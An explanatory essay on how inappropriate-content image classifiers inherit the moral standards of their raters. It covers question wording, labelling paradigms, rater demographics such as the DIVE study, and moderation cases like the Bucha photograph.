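# Whose moral standard an image classifier for inappropriate content applies

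## What it means for a classifier to call an image inappropriate

An image classifier for inappropriate content is a program that labels a picture as either acceptable or inappropriate. Social networks use such programs to find posts that may break their rules. Researchers run them over large image collections to find material that could disturb people or that a new model should perhaps not learn from. Developers usually build a classifier by showing images to a group of people, asking them a question about each one, and training the program to reproduce their answers. Its labels therefore depend on who those people were, what they were asked, and why.

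A photograph that a Facebook user in Latvia posted in April 2022 suggests how much careful people can differ. It shows a street and a person lying face down, apparently dead, next to a fallen bicycle. No wounds are visible. Meta, which owns Facebook, later confirmed that the picture shows the victim of a shooting in Bucha, Ukraine. The user, a journalist, called it the "most innocuous" of the pictures documenting the crimes there. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, recounts the case in its ruling *Russian poem* (2022). Two Meta reviewers in turn found that the post, whose text likened Russian soldiers to Nazis, broke the rule on hate speech. Meta later restored the post, but three weeks after that it put a warning screen over the photograph, saying that it showed a violent death. A majority of the Board held that the screen was also a mistake.

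Suppose a classifier had flagged this photograph as inappropriate. Knowing how a classifier reaches such a verdict helps us understand what it would mean.

### From ratings to a verdict

A classifier is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values using examples with answers attached. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a label as the "answer" part of an example. An email might be labeled "spam" or "not spam", and a picture "inappropriate" or "acceptable". The people who judge the images are called raters, or annotators, and all the raters for one dataset make up its rater pool. A rating is one rater's answer about one image. When several raters judge the same image, the makers of the dataset combine their ratings into a single label, for instance by averaging.

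During training, the program computes a score for each image in a batch, say between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the scores come close to the labels, and if training has gone well, they also do so for images that weren't used in training. Visual patterns that occur together with a label in the dataset affect the score. If the raters marked most bloody pictures as inappropriate, the program learns to give images with blood a higher score without anyone writing a rule about blood.

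The program flags an image when its score is above a threshold that somebody has set. ("Threshold" is also the word for the cut-off at which an average rating becomes the label "inappropriate".) Google points out that a person chooses the classifier's threshold and that training does not produce it. In Google's example, a patient with a score of 0.95 is classified as ill when the threshold is 0.94. A year later, after engineers have raised the threshold to 0.97, the same patient with the same score is classified as healthy.

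Developers often start from a pre-trained model, which has already been trained on a very large general dataset, and adapt it with a much smaller set of labelled images. CLIP, the main pre-trained model discussed below, learned from more than 400 million pairs of images and texts. The people who wrote those texts probably also have some influence on the classifier's verdicts, although they weren't asked to judge what is inappropriate.

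### Four claims in one word

When somebody calls a picture inappropriate, they may be making any of at least four claims:

- The image shows something wrong, such as a killing.
- The image upsets people who see it.
- The image breaks a rule, such as a social network's ban on nudity.
- The image does not belong here, in this setting and in front of this audience.

The Bucha photograph shows the result of a killing, and at least one user disliked it enough to report it as violent and graphic. It was harder to decide whether it broke a rule. Meta's public policy put warning screens over images of a person's violent death, and Meta knew that somebody had shot this person. The Board's majority instead relied on Meta's internal guidance for moderators, looked for clear signs of violence in the picture itself, and found none. A program that receives only the picture can at best judge by what is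 visible in it, as the majority did, and not by what happened. The Board was clear that the photograph could stay on Facebook without a screen, even though it shows a wrong. The user argued that people need to understand what is happening in wartime, which makes the wrong a reason to show the picture.

An image can also break a rule and still be appropriate to show. In September 2016 Facebook cited its nudity policy when it took down the Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack, which Norway's largest newspaper, Aftenposten, had posted. After protests, including from Norway's prime minister, the company put the picture back. A spokesperson said the value of sharing it outweighed the value of protecting the community by removing it (Daily Sabah, *Facebook slammed over censoring iconic Vietnam War photo*, 2016). The company had changed its view of whether the nudity policy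 should decide the case, though the photograph and the policy were the same as before.

The following month two Facebook vice-presidents, Kaplan and Osofsky (2016), promised in *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards* to allow more newsworthy items that would otherwise violate the standards. They added that a picture of nudity or violence can be acceptable in some places but offensive or even illegal in others. Meta still makes exceptions for newsworthy content, but rarely. Its *Our approach to newsworthy content* reports 44 such decisions between June 2024 and June 2025, and says that judging newsworthiness "can be highly subjective".

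The reverse mistake is to flag an image that the rules allow. In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms for an awareness campaign, five of them with visible nipples, and a classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* explains that Facebook's written rules, which also governed Instagram, expressly allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness, but the automated system had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese on the image. The pictures did contain nudity in the ordinary sense, so the classifier was arguably right about what it had learned to detect. The company's error was to treat the label "nudity" as a finding that the post broke the rules. Facebook restored the post in December, after the campaign month had ended.

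### What the raters think and what is so

Each of the four claims, especially those about wrongness and about what belongs, can also be descriptive or normative. "Most raters in this pool judged the image inappropriate" is a descriptive claim, which anyone with the ratings can check by counting. "The image is inappropriate" is a normative claim, and whoever makes it takes a position on how people ought to regard or treat the image. Barrett (2026) makes the same distinction in *Morality*, noting that the word can refer to what actually is good or bad, or to what people judge to be so.

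The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* explains that someone outside a group can accept a complete and correct account of the group's morality without this implying anything about how they think people should behave. The entry compares morality with food. People regard some indigestible things as food and don't regard many nutritious things as food, so a list of what they regard as food doesn't settle what it would be rational to eat.

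Training and testing concern the descriptive claim only. The standard measure of success is accuracy:

accuracy = (number of images on which verdict and label agree) ÷ (number of images tested)

Two rater pools, A and B, could each label 40 of the same 100 images inappropriate but agree on only 30 of them, so that each pool flags 10 images the other passes. A classifier that reproduces A's labels perfectly is then 100% accurate by A's labels and 80% accurate by B's, because the pools differ on 20 images. A classifier trained to reproduce B's labels perfectly has the reverse scores. Each classifier matches its own pool's labels perfectly, but the two contradict each other on 20 images, and their accuracy can't be used to determine which pool is right.

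This problem hardly comes up for many other tasks, because the verdicts can be compared with something besides opinion. Google defines "ground truth" as "Reality" and gives the example of a model that predicts whether a student will graduate within six years, which can be checked after six years. No such event will ever settle whether the Bucha photograph was inappropriate, so the formula uses the label, a summary of opinions, in place of reality. High accuracy on new images then means that the program forecasts well how this pool of people would have answered, which can be very useful to know.

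Some philosophers deny that there is any morality beyond the codes that actual groups and individuals hold, so they would not accept that the raters' opinions fall short of some further moral fact. They would still need to say which group's code a given classifier should follow.

Researchers had this argument over Delphi, a 2021 language model trained on crowd judgements about actions described in words. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that presented Delphi, calls the approach descriptive and contrasts "people think abandoning babies is bad" with "abandoning babies is bad". A reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objects that moral judgements are prescriptions, so a model that issues them inevitably creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intended. It adds that a set of norms to live by should be free of the contradictions that a good description of many people's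 views will contain.

One possible answer is to have the model report percentages, so that nobody mistakes its output for a ruling. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) questions what that would achieve, asking how a machine should act if 70% of annotators think an action is right and 30% think it is wrong. It cites a 2018 study in which most respondents preferred that a self-driving car run over business executives rather than homeless people, and overweight people rather than athletes. The study may describe the respondents' preferences accurately, but few people would want a carmaker to adopt them.

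The same confusion occurs beyond Delphi. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (2023), a survey of research on language processing, lists thirteen papers whose models learn mainly from descriptive data but output normative judgements. It calls this the "is-ought" problem, an old term from philosophy.

The Delphi paper is right about what the training data contain, but its critics are also right about how people will take the output. With image classifiers, this matters more when an operator uses the output to trigger an action such as deletion. The operator is then also assuming that whatever this pool of raters would call inappropriate does not belong on the service. That assumption may be reasonable, for example if the raters resemble the service's users and were asked what they want to see there. But the operator needs to defend it separately, because high accuracy does not justify it.

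### Question 16

The recurring example in this subject takes its name from a questionnaire. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every machine learning dataset come with a document about its origin, contents and proper uses, as electronic components come with datasheets. The paper lists questions for dataset makers to answer, and the sixteenth is whether anything in the dataset, "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety", and if so, why.

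The wording describes an image's effect on a viewer without specifying who the viewer is. A picture of a spider makes some people anxious, and a swastika makes different people anxious for different reasons. Because the wording includes "might", a strict reader would have to answer yes for almost any large collection of photographs.

In practice, dataset makers either imagine a viewer who might be offended or rely on someone else's judgement. The datasheet in *Machine Translation for Nko* (2023), which covers texts in a West African language, mentions religious passages that "some people may find offensive or threatening". *RedCaps* (2021), a collection of some 12 million images with captions from Reddit, was too large for its makers to inspect. They chose forums that Reddit did not mark "not safe for work", dropped captions containing any of 400 potentially offensive words or phrases, and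 dropped images that an off-the-shelf detector flagged. Each filter applied the standard of whoever had marked the forums, compiled the list or trained the detector, and the answer to the datasheet question about offensive content still does not specify who might take offence. The question is still in use. *UHR-Micro* (2026), a benchmark of remote-sensing images, answers only that the dataset does not intentionally include offensive, insulting or graphic content.

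Gebru and colleagues did not want anyone to automate the answers to datasheet questions, because they hoped that writing them would make dataset makers reflect. This is difficult for a dataset as large as RedCaps, whose makers checked 50,000 images by hand and found one with nudity. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) therefore built a classifier, Q16, to find images for a person to review. They adapted CLIP using images that 2,716 people had rated, largely on moral grounds. They warned that the result "may primarily mirror the moral compass and social expectations of the 2,716 annotators", and that what counts as inappropriate depends on the user and the task. They therefore advised against removing the images Q16 flags and left the selection to the dataset's users.

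## Wording the question that raters answer

The makers of a dataset set part of the moral standard when they write the question for raters, before they recruit anyone to answer it. The 2,716 people whose ratings were used to build Q16 mostly judged how moral or immoral the content of a photograph was. If the same people, with the same values, had instead reported how much each photograph upset them or whether it broke a rule, Q16 would probably flag somewhat different images.

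In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) showed raters an AI-generated picture along with the request that produced it, "Red paint over man sleeping". Asked why the picture might be harmful, 28 raters chose violent content, while four answered that it was not harmful. One rater wrote that it "Shows a man covered in blood". Another thought some people could see it as violent, but pointed out that the description mentions paint.

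Suppose a picture shows a man covered in red liquid, and a rater has to answer "Does this portray something immoral?" She must first decide what the picture portrays, and her own reaction to the red liquid is irrelevant. If the man is asleep and covered in paint, at worst somebody played a prank on him. If he is bleeding, somebody may have attacked him, or he may have had an accident, which may be nobody's fault.

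When the question is "How harmful is this to you?", a rater who has read the request and isn't squeamish can honestly answer "not at all", even if she believes attacking a sleeping man would be very wrong.

To answer "How harmful would others find it?", the rater has to predict other people's reactions, which means imagining who they are and what they know. People who see the picture without the request will probably mistake the paint for blood, as several raters remarked, so she may give it a high score on their behalf.

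When raters are asked "Does it break this rule?", the answer depends on the rule. The picture is allowed under a ban on images of blood, because paint is not blood, but it breaks a ban on images that appear to show a badly injured person. The rater's own morals and how easily they are disturbed should not matter in either case.

One careful person could therefore answer "no", "not at all", "very" and "yes" to the four questions without contradicting herself. The first two answers would label the picture acceptable, and the last two would label it inappropriate.

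Smaller changes of wording also matter, though less. *It's not right but it's permitted* (2017), a moral psychology study, compared several terms for asking about an action and found subtle but relevant differences. Changing the action's legal status affected people's judgements under every term, but most when they judged whether it was impermissible. Words like "permitted" seem to make people think of the law as well as right and wrong.

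### Noting features or judging violations

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) shows that asking raters what is in an image produces different labels from asking them directly whether the image breaks a rule. If a rule bans visible blood, for example, raters asked the factual question report only whether they see blood, and a program infers the violation. A designer may choose this method in the hope of avoiding moral judgement altogether.

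The researchers invented four codes, each with three forbidden features. Anything with at least one of the features broke the code:

- Clothing in an office or school must not show a lot of skin, carry text or graphics, or include short shorts or a short skirt.
- School meals must not have a high sugar content, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
- Dogs in an apartment building must not be large, badly groomed or aggressive in appearance.
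- Comments in an online forum must not be negative about characteristics such as race or religion, threaten anyone, or use obscene language.

The first three codes had 2,000 images each, and the fourth had 2,000 comments. For every item, 20 people answered yes or no for each of the three features without seeing the code, and the researchers inferred a violation whenever a person said yes to at least one feature. Another 20 people read the code, said directly whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

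The share of raters whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the two groups by about 10 percentage points for the average outfit or comment and about 20 for the average meal or dog. The inferred labels were usually harsher, exceeding the direct ones on average by less than 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments, 37.8% of individual meals, and 63% of meals whose features were in dispute.

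Some of this gap could arise because a person who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. If all three features are absent and she wrongly says yes to each one time in ten, she will report a violation 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). But this can't explain the whole gap, because the people who judged violations directly also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. For example, raters were less likely to call the same dog "large" when its size would get it banned.

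Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations. Telling the first group what the judgement was for, such as clothes for an office or school, did not close the gap. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the judgement. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Calling a dog large only describes it, whereas finding that it breaks a rule could mean its owner has to move out. This seems plausible to me, but the experiment did not test it.

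The right labels depend on what the classifier is for. Balagopalan and colleagues argue for the direct labels, since the aim is usually to automate the judgements that people make when they enforce a rule. A building manager who wants strict enforcement might prefer the inferred labels, but a weight limit would work better, because "large" is vague and the inferred labels are therefore no more objective than the direct ones.

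The researchers then trained a model on each kind of label and tested both on new items with direct labels. For the images they used ResNet-50, a pre-trained image network. In all four settings, the model trained on inferred violations was less accurate and produced more false positives. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. Because the test used direct labels, the model trained on direct labels had an advantage, so the size of the loss is more informative than its existence. The researchers had also picked items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, and an ordinary stream of images would contain more clear cases. None of the three image codes concerned violence.

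Separating facts from judgements can still be useful if the judgement isn't left to a formula. In *NoRA* (2026), a dataset about how to act in situations filmed from a first-person view, raters list five to ten visible facts, then connect them to reasons for acting. They avoid words such as "rude" or "inappropriate" where they can describe the evidence instead. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation, breaks platforms' rules for posts with images and text into small conditions. It leaves out cases that depend on intent, identity or a user's history when the material provides no evidence of these. This makes the labels easier to defend, but good results on the test are weak evidence of how well a model handles such cases.

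### Raters' own views or a guideline

A designer also has to decide whether raters should give their own opinion or apply someone else's rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. Descriptive labelling works like a survey and records what different people believe. In prescriptive labelling, the dataset's makers write one belief into a guideline and ask every rater to apply it. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for labels based on features, and would count both of these approaches as descriptive.)

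To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

| What the group received | Average agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
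| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the first group, so its kappa is low even though its members agreed 73.9% of the time. The third group had a short definition of hate speech to apply, yet its members agreed no more than people who were simply giving their opinion, and they tended to disagree about the same tweets. A short definition was evidently not enough to make people apply a common standard. The second group had a detailed guideline, but the researchers had also told its members to set their feelings aside, so the guideline may not be the only reason they agreed more.

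The experiment was small, and the researchers had chosen tweets on which earlier raters had split two to one. High agreement also doesn't make a guideline right, since sixty people could consistently apply a bad rule.

Descriptive labels are useful for finding out who objects to what and for estimating how acceptable users would find a classifier's verdicts. However, representing a population requires many raters per image, perhaps dozens or hundreds, and it is hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a careless answer. Prescriptive labels suit a company that wants to enforce its own content policy. If raters disagree, either one of them has misapplied the guideline or the guideline has a gap. Because the guideline is in writing, outsiders can also read it and object to it. *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, explicitly adopts prescriptive labelling and instructs raters to follow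 the definitions strictly.

Many datasets fall between the two. Röttger and colleagues mention a hate speech dataset with 11 detailed criteria, one of which is whether a tweet uses a "problematic" hashtag. Each rater has to decide what is problematic, so the labels don't follow from the written criteria. They aren't a fair survey of opinion either, because the raters were trying to apply criteria. If somebody whose post was removed complains, the dataset's makers and the raters can each hold the other responsible for the label, since the makers wrote the instructions and the raters interpreted them.

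Raters can disagree even when they follow a careful guideline. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labelled posts from the social network Bluesky using a guideline that its makers had already finalised. They disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample. They settled 21 of these by discussion, which also led to a better guideline, and a third person decided the other 10. With the improved guideline, the two still disagreed on 120 posts that resembled moderated ones and on 163 that Bluesky had moderated, and a third person decided these too. Most of the disputes concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats. In total, the labels of 293 posts depend on a third person's judgement as well as the guideline.

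### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The word "harmful" leaves open who is harmed. Wang and colleagues asked 637 raters to score, from 0 to 4, how harmful or offensive they found each picture and how harmful or offensive "any other people" would find it. Each rater judged about 50 of 1,000 pictures from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of requests designed to make image generators produce unsafe content. The researchers told raters to draw on their own values and experiences, which made this descriptive labelling.

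About 79% of the raters gave higher average scores for others than for themselves, 11% gave lower ones, and the rest gave equal scores. Men averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women averaged 0.98 and 1.21.

If "others" means people like the raters, these forecasts were too high, because the raters' scores for themselves show how such people reacted. But the raters may have had more vulnerable viewers in mind. One rater worried about people who had lived through the attacks of 11 September 2001. Raters may also have read "any other people" as "anyone at all", and almost any picture will offend someone. The word "might" in Question 16 creates the same difficulty.

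Psychologists have long observed that people expect media to affect others more than themselves, which is called the third-person effect. Zhang (2023), in *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, found this effect in two American surveys about sexual, alcohol-related and violent content, which also measured support for censorship. Support was higher among people who thought the content harmed others, but for offence, it was linked mainly to being offended oneself. Among 544 students, support for censoring pornography correlated at 0.55 with finding it offensive oneself and at 0.29 with thinking that other Americans did. A designer who wants labels that predict what people would like removed should therefore ask about harm and offence separately. Wang and colleagues combined them in a single question, so the two can't be separated in their scores.

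The choice of question also affects how much groups of raters appear to differ. For harm to themselves, Black raters averaged 1.09 and White raters 0.70, a gap of 0.39. For harm to others, the averages were 1.23 and 1.04, a gap of 0.19. The gap between women and men also shrank, from 0.21 to 0.08. Raters seem to have agreed more about how the public would react than about their own reactions. The paper's agreement scores fit this, at 0.658 for harm to others and 0.568 for harm to self, although its text states that raters were more consistent about themselves. A designer who aims for high agreement would choose the question about others, and the labels would then be based on guesses about people who had not seen the pictures.

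### What raters count as harm

The raters could also comment on each picture, and they left 5,372 comments. These don't represent all raters equally, because a third of the raters wrote none and 90 wrote more than 20 each, which makes up at least a third of the total.

Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of these were about pictures the rater had marked as violent, but the next largest number were about pictures marked as not harmful. One rater wrote of the man under red paint, "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood". Raters can evidently be frightened by a picture without judging it harmful, and when asked about harm, each has to decide how much the fright should count.

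Distorted faces and bodies, a common fault of image generators, caused similar trouble. The instructions did not mention image quality. One rater took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain", while another wrote that a different picture was not harmful at all and that the man just had "a bit of a distorted face". If enough raters mark distorted faces as harmful, a classifier trained on their answers will learn to flag them, and it might then also flag photographs of real people with facial differences.

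Wang and colleagues also looked for moral themes in the comments, using a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. One is purity, the wish to avoid physical or spiritual contamination, which psychologists associate with disgust. Comments that touched on purity were associated with higher harm scores, about as strongly as comments about care or equality. The words in the requests that best predicted purity comments included "nudity", "naked" and "revealing". Raters who object to nudity for this reason may not think that it injures anyone. But the form's list of possible reasons included that a picture "conflicts with other values", so their objection could still be recorded as harm.

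The evidence on purity is weaker than these results suggest, because a language model, GPT-4o, did the coding. The researchers tested it on 5,000 Reddit posts that trained people had already coded. Of the posts it tagged with purity, only 31% had the same tag from people, and it missed 80% of the posts that people had tagged with purity. The researchers' own reading of the comments does support a role for disgust, though how large a role is uncertain. Raters made remarks like "eww" and "yuk", and nudity often seemed to matter more to them than violence or stereotypes.

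### Order and layout

Raters' answers can shift even when the concepts in the question stay the same. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Raters found hate speech in 46.6% of the tweets when the question about it came first, on its own screen, and in 39.3% when that question came second.

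Replacing the raters with language models doesn't solve this problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets under 12 versions of the task. All versions used the same definitions but differed in the order of the questions, whether the tweets came singly or in batches of six, and whether the model also had to state its confidence. The models usually repeated their labels when they received the same version again, which could easily give a designer false confidence. Across versions, however, the share of tweets they flagged had a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, compared with about 3 for people labelling the same tweets under five versions. Both studies concern text, and the effects for pictures could be larger or smaller.

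### The designer's choices

A small trial with a few versions of the task can reveal most of these problems before the main work begins.

| Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Ask about morality, feelings, other people's feelings or a rule | Raters who gave the same answer explain it in ways that fit different questions |
| Ask for raters' own views or give them a guideline | Raters with the guideline agree no more than people who give their own opinion |
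| Ask for features or for violations | Violations inferred from features clearly outnumber those that raters find directly |
| Ask about harm to the rater or to others | Forecasts for a named group are well above what its members report |
| Show the picture alone or with its caption | Raters disagree about what the picture shows, such as blood or paint |
| Say whether ugliness and distortion count, or leave it open | Malformed but harmless pictures receive the label "inappropriate" |
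| Fix the order and layout of the questions | Reversing the order changes the share of flagged pictures |

People who later use the dataset can check for these signs only if they know what the raters read, so Balagopalan and colleagues want dataset makers to disclose their labelling prompts. A paraphrase is not enough, because it can leave out part of what raters were asked. In the main text of the paper by Wang and colleagues, for example, the second question is "How harmful would others find this?", and only the appendix shows that raters had to consider "any other people" and offence as well as harm.

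## Choosing raters and measuring how far groups differ

Designers who ask the same question can still get different labels if they recruit different people. The 2,716 people whose ratings Q16 is based on lived in the United States and Australia. Raters from Egypt or Japan, or a different mix of Americans, might have produced a different classifier. The evidence indicates that groups differ on average, sometimes enough to change an image's label. But people within a group also vary so much that knowing a person's gender, age or ethnicity barely helps predict how they will rate a particular image.

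### A balanced rater pool

The harm scores that Wang and colleagues analysed come from DIVE, a dataset designed for comparing groups of raters. In *Whose View of Safety*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) report that they combined two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups to form 30 groups, such as "Black women aged 18 to 27". They hired 23 to 25 people for each group through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025) lists 707 raters, of whom the researchers excluded 70 for poor-quality answers. The remaining 637 gave 31,980 ratings of 1,000 AI-generated pictures. Every picture received about 32 ratings, from people in 20 to 30 of the groups.

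DIVE's pool of raters was balanced across demographic groups. About a fifth of the raters were Black, a larger share than in either Britain or the United States. Balancing the pool lets researchers measure each group fairly precisely, but it also means that the average over all raters doesn't represent any real public.

The recruitment rules also narrowed the pool in ways that the 30 groups don't show. Raters had to be in the United States or the United Kingdom, speak fluent English and have at least a technical or community college education. They had also opted in to studies with harmful content, so the pool excludes people who avoid such content altogether, who might have given the highest scores. Some of the categories are also odd. For example, "East Asian" includes people whom Prolific lists as Middle Eastern.

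Even the check for careless work could affect the standard. One sign that led the researchers to inspect a rater's answers by hand was choosing "not harmful" more than 35 times, which a tolerant rater might do as well as a careless one.

Inter-rater reliability, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was only 0.24 for the whole pool. The raters disagreed about three quarters as much as they would have if their scores had been shuffled at random.

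### Pictures chosen because people disagreed

This figure would probably be much higher for ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues favored images for DIVE that people had already disagreed about. They took the images from Adversarial Nibbler, whose participants had submitted each one as unsafe. Five raters trained in safety policy had then judged every image. Rastogi and colleagues counted the "unsafe" votes out of six, including the submitter's, and within each topic they picked the images with the most evenly split votes first.

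| "Unsafe" votes out of six | Share of the original collection | Share of DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the submitter only) | 34% | 37% |
| 2 to 4 | 17% | 53% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 44% | 6% |

Choosing images that are likely to divide raters is a sensible way to study disagreement, because asking 32 people about a picture that everyone finds horrifying reveals little. But a social network's daily stream consists largely of images that few people would call harmful, such as photographs of holidays and meals. DIVE therefore overstates how often raters disagree about ordinary images, and probably also how much groups differ over them. It is more useful for finding out which groups differ and what they differ about.

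### What a probability of 0.55 means

Rastogi and colleagues compared groups with the Mann-Whitney test, which is based on a simple question. If you pick one woman's score and one man's score at random, how likely is the woman's to be higher? In the usual version of the measure, ties count half:

P = probability that her score is higher + ½ × probability that the scores are equal

A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to give higher scores. To control for other differences, the researchers compared women only with men of the same age group and ethnicity, on pictures about the same topic, and then averaged the results. They compared ethnic groups and age groups in a similar way.

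| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18 to 27 above ages 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The researchers report statistically significant differences by gender, ethnicity and age. The age difference is tiny, but with nearly 32,000 ratings even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The gaps are again narrower for harm to others.

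Suppose that 40% of the pairs of scores are ties. A value of 0.55 then means that the woman gives the higher score in 35% of pairs and the man in 25%, because half of the ties are added to the woman's share (0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55). If you always guessed that the woman had given the higher score, and settled ties with a coin toss, you would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even for Black and White raters, the pair with the largest gap, always guessing the group that tends to score higher would be wrong 43% of the time.

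These figures probably understate the gap on any single picture. The two scores must be for the same topic but can be for very different pictures, which adds noise and pulls the result towards 0.5.

Average scores for harm to oneself differed by about 0.2 points between women and men and 0.4 between Black and White raters, on the scale from 0 to 4.

Part of the gap may come from who is in the pictures. The requests mention women and girls nearly twice as often as men and boys, and Black people disproportionately often. A collection full of insulting pictures of elderly White men might well produce different gaps. These numbers can't settle the moral question of whether the people a picture depicts should have more say about it.

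### Agreement within a group

If a group has its own standard, its members should agree with each other more than with outsiders. Rastogi and colleagues checked this by calculating reliability within each group and between the group and everyone else, using the higher of each rater's two harm scores.

| Group | Reliability within the group | Reliability with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.24 | 0.24 |
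| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| White raters | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Black raters aged 28 to 43 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Black raters aged 18 to 27 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| East Asian raters aged 44 and over | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Women agreed with each other about as much as they agreed with men. Black raters under 44 were the clearest exception to this pattern. They and Black raters as a whole were the only groups whose members still agreed significantly more with each other than with outsiders after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. But even among the youngest Black raters, reliability was only 0.33. It would be misleading to speak of a single Black or female standard for these pictures.

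Older East Asian raters agreed with each other less than with everyone else. This could be chance, but it is also less surprising because the category combines East Asia with the Middle East.

### Pictures that one group flags and the rest pass

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated how labels would change if a company hired raters from only one group. Companies often collect only three to five ratings per image, so for each image they drew five ratings from one group and five from all other raters, and compared each average with a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and counted an image only if the group flagged it and the others passed it in at least half of the draws.

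Most of the differences were over the 450 pictures about bias, such as stereotypes of a nationality. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 of these (5 to 6%) that other raters passed, while White raters passed 17 that the others flagged. In each of the three categories (bias, sexual content and violence), women flagged 9 to 14 pictures that men passed. Existing safety classifiers also passed many of the bias pictures that DIVE's raters found harmful.

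The rule about half of the draws protects against luck less well than it seems to, because each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per picture. If both sides had the same probability p of flagging a picture, the first would flag it and the second pass it with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%. But repeatedly drawing five of about six ratings means asking nearly the same people each time. If two of the six happen to be unusually strict, the picture may count as one that their group flags, even though six other members might have passed it.

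Some of the 24 to 28 pictures were probably singled out by chance, but Rastogi and colleagues don't report how many a random set of raters of the same size would have singled out. Chance doesn't as easily explain why three minority groups were stricter than the rest and White raters more lenient, especially since the averages show the same tendency.

### Changing the country

Little of this shows how Q16 would differ if its raters had lived elsewhere. The photographs used to build Q16 come from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a collection of 2,941 images that people in the United States and Australia rated. The closest evidence comes from *The Dutch moral foundations stimulus database* (2024), for which 586 people in the Netherlands rated 120 of those images, with about 22 ratings per image.

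The researchers chose 50 photographs from the moral side of the original scale, 50 from the immoral side and 20 neutral ones. On a scale from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral), Dutch raters gave the moral photographs an average of 3.66 and the immoral ones 2.64, so they broadly agreed with the original raters. But on average they rated eight of the 50 originally immoral photographs as moral, and four of the 50 originally moral ones as immoral. More conservative raters found the photographs slightly more moral, with a correlation of 0.15.

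Dutch raters also saw less of a connection between the photographs and most of the moral concerns they were meant to illustrate. For purity, the original raters had given the highest scores mainly to photographs of prostitution and recreational drug use, which the Dutch tend to tolerate. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked the photographs with the highest original scores, and a second group's scores for such photographs are usually less extreme. The agreement may also be better than it would be for SMID as a whole, because the researchers had looked for photographs with one clear moral theme, and the Netherlands is culturally fairly close to the United States and Australia.

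The best evidence from a wider range of countries is about text. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments in English. Each person rated 35 comments and five test items on a five-point scale, then answered a questionnaire about moral values. They grouped the countries into eight regions, and 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly. Average scores were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the region that includes China, Japan and Vietnam (both 0.80).

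These regional differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or social status. Giving half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language made the regions somewhat more alike but did not remove the differences. China had by far the lowest scores, and its raters were unusually concentrated between ages 30 and 50, so the researchers repeated the analysis without them and still found regional differences. All participants had to read English well, and in Egypt or Vietnam such people may not be typical of the population.

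Differences between individuals nevertheless accounted for 39.5% of the variance in scores, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Moral values, particularly concern about preventing harm and about purity, explained part of the regional gap. But how a person compared with their compatriots mattered more. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on concern about harm rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, whereas the country's average had no significant effect.

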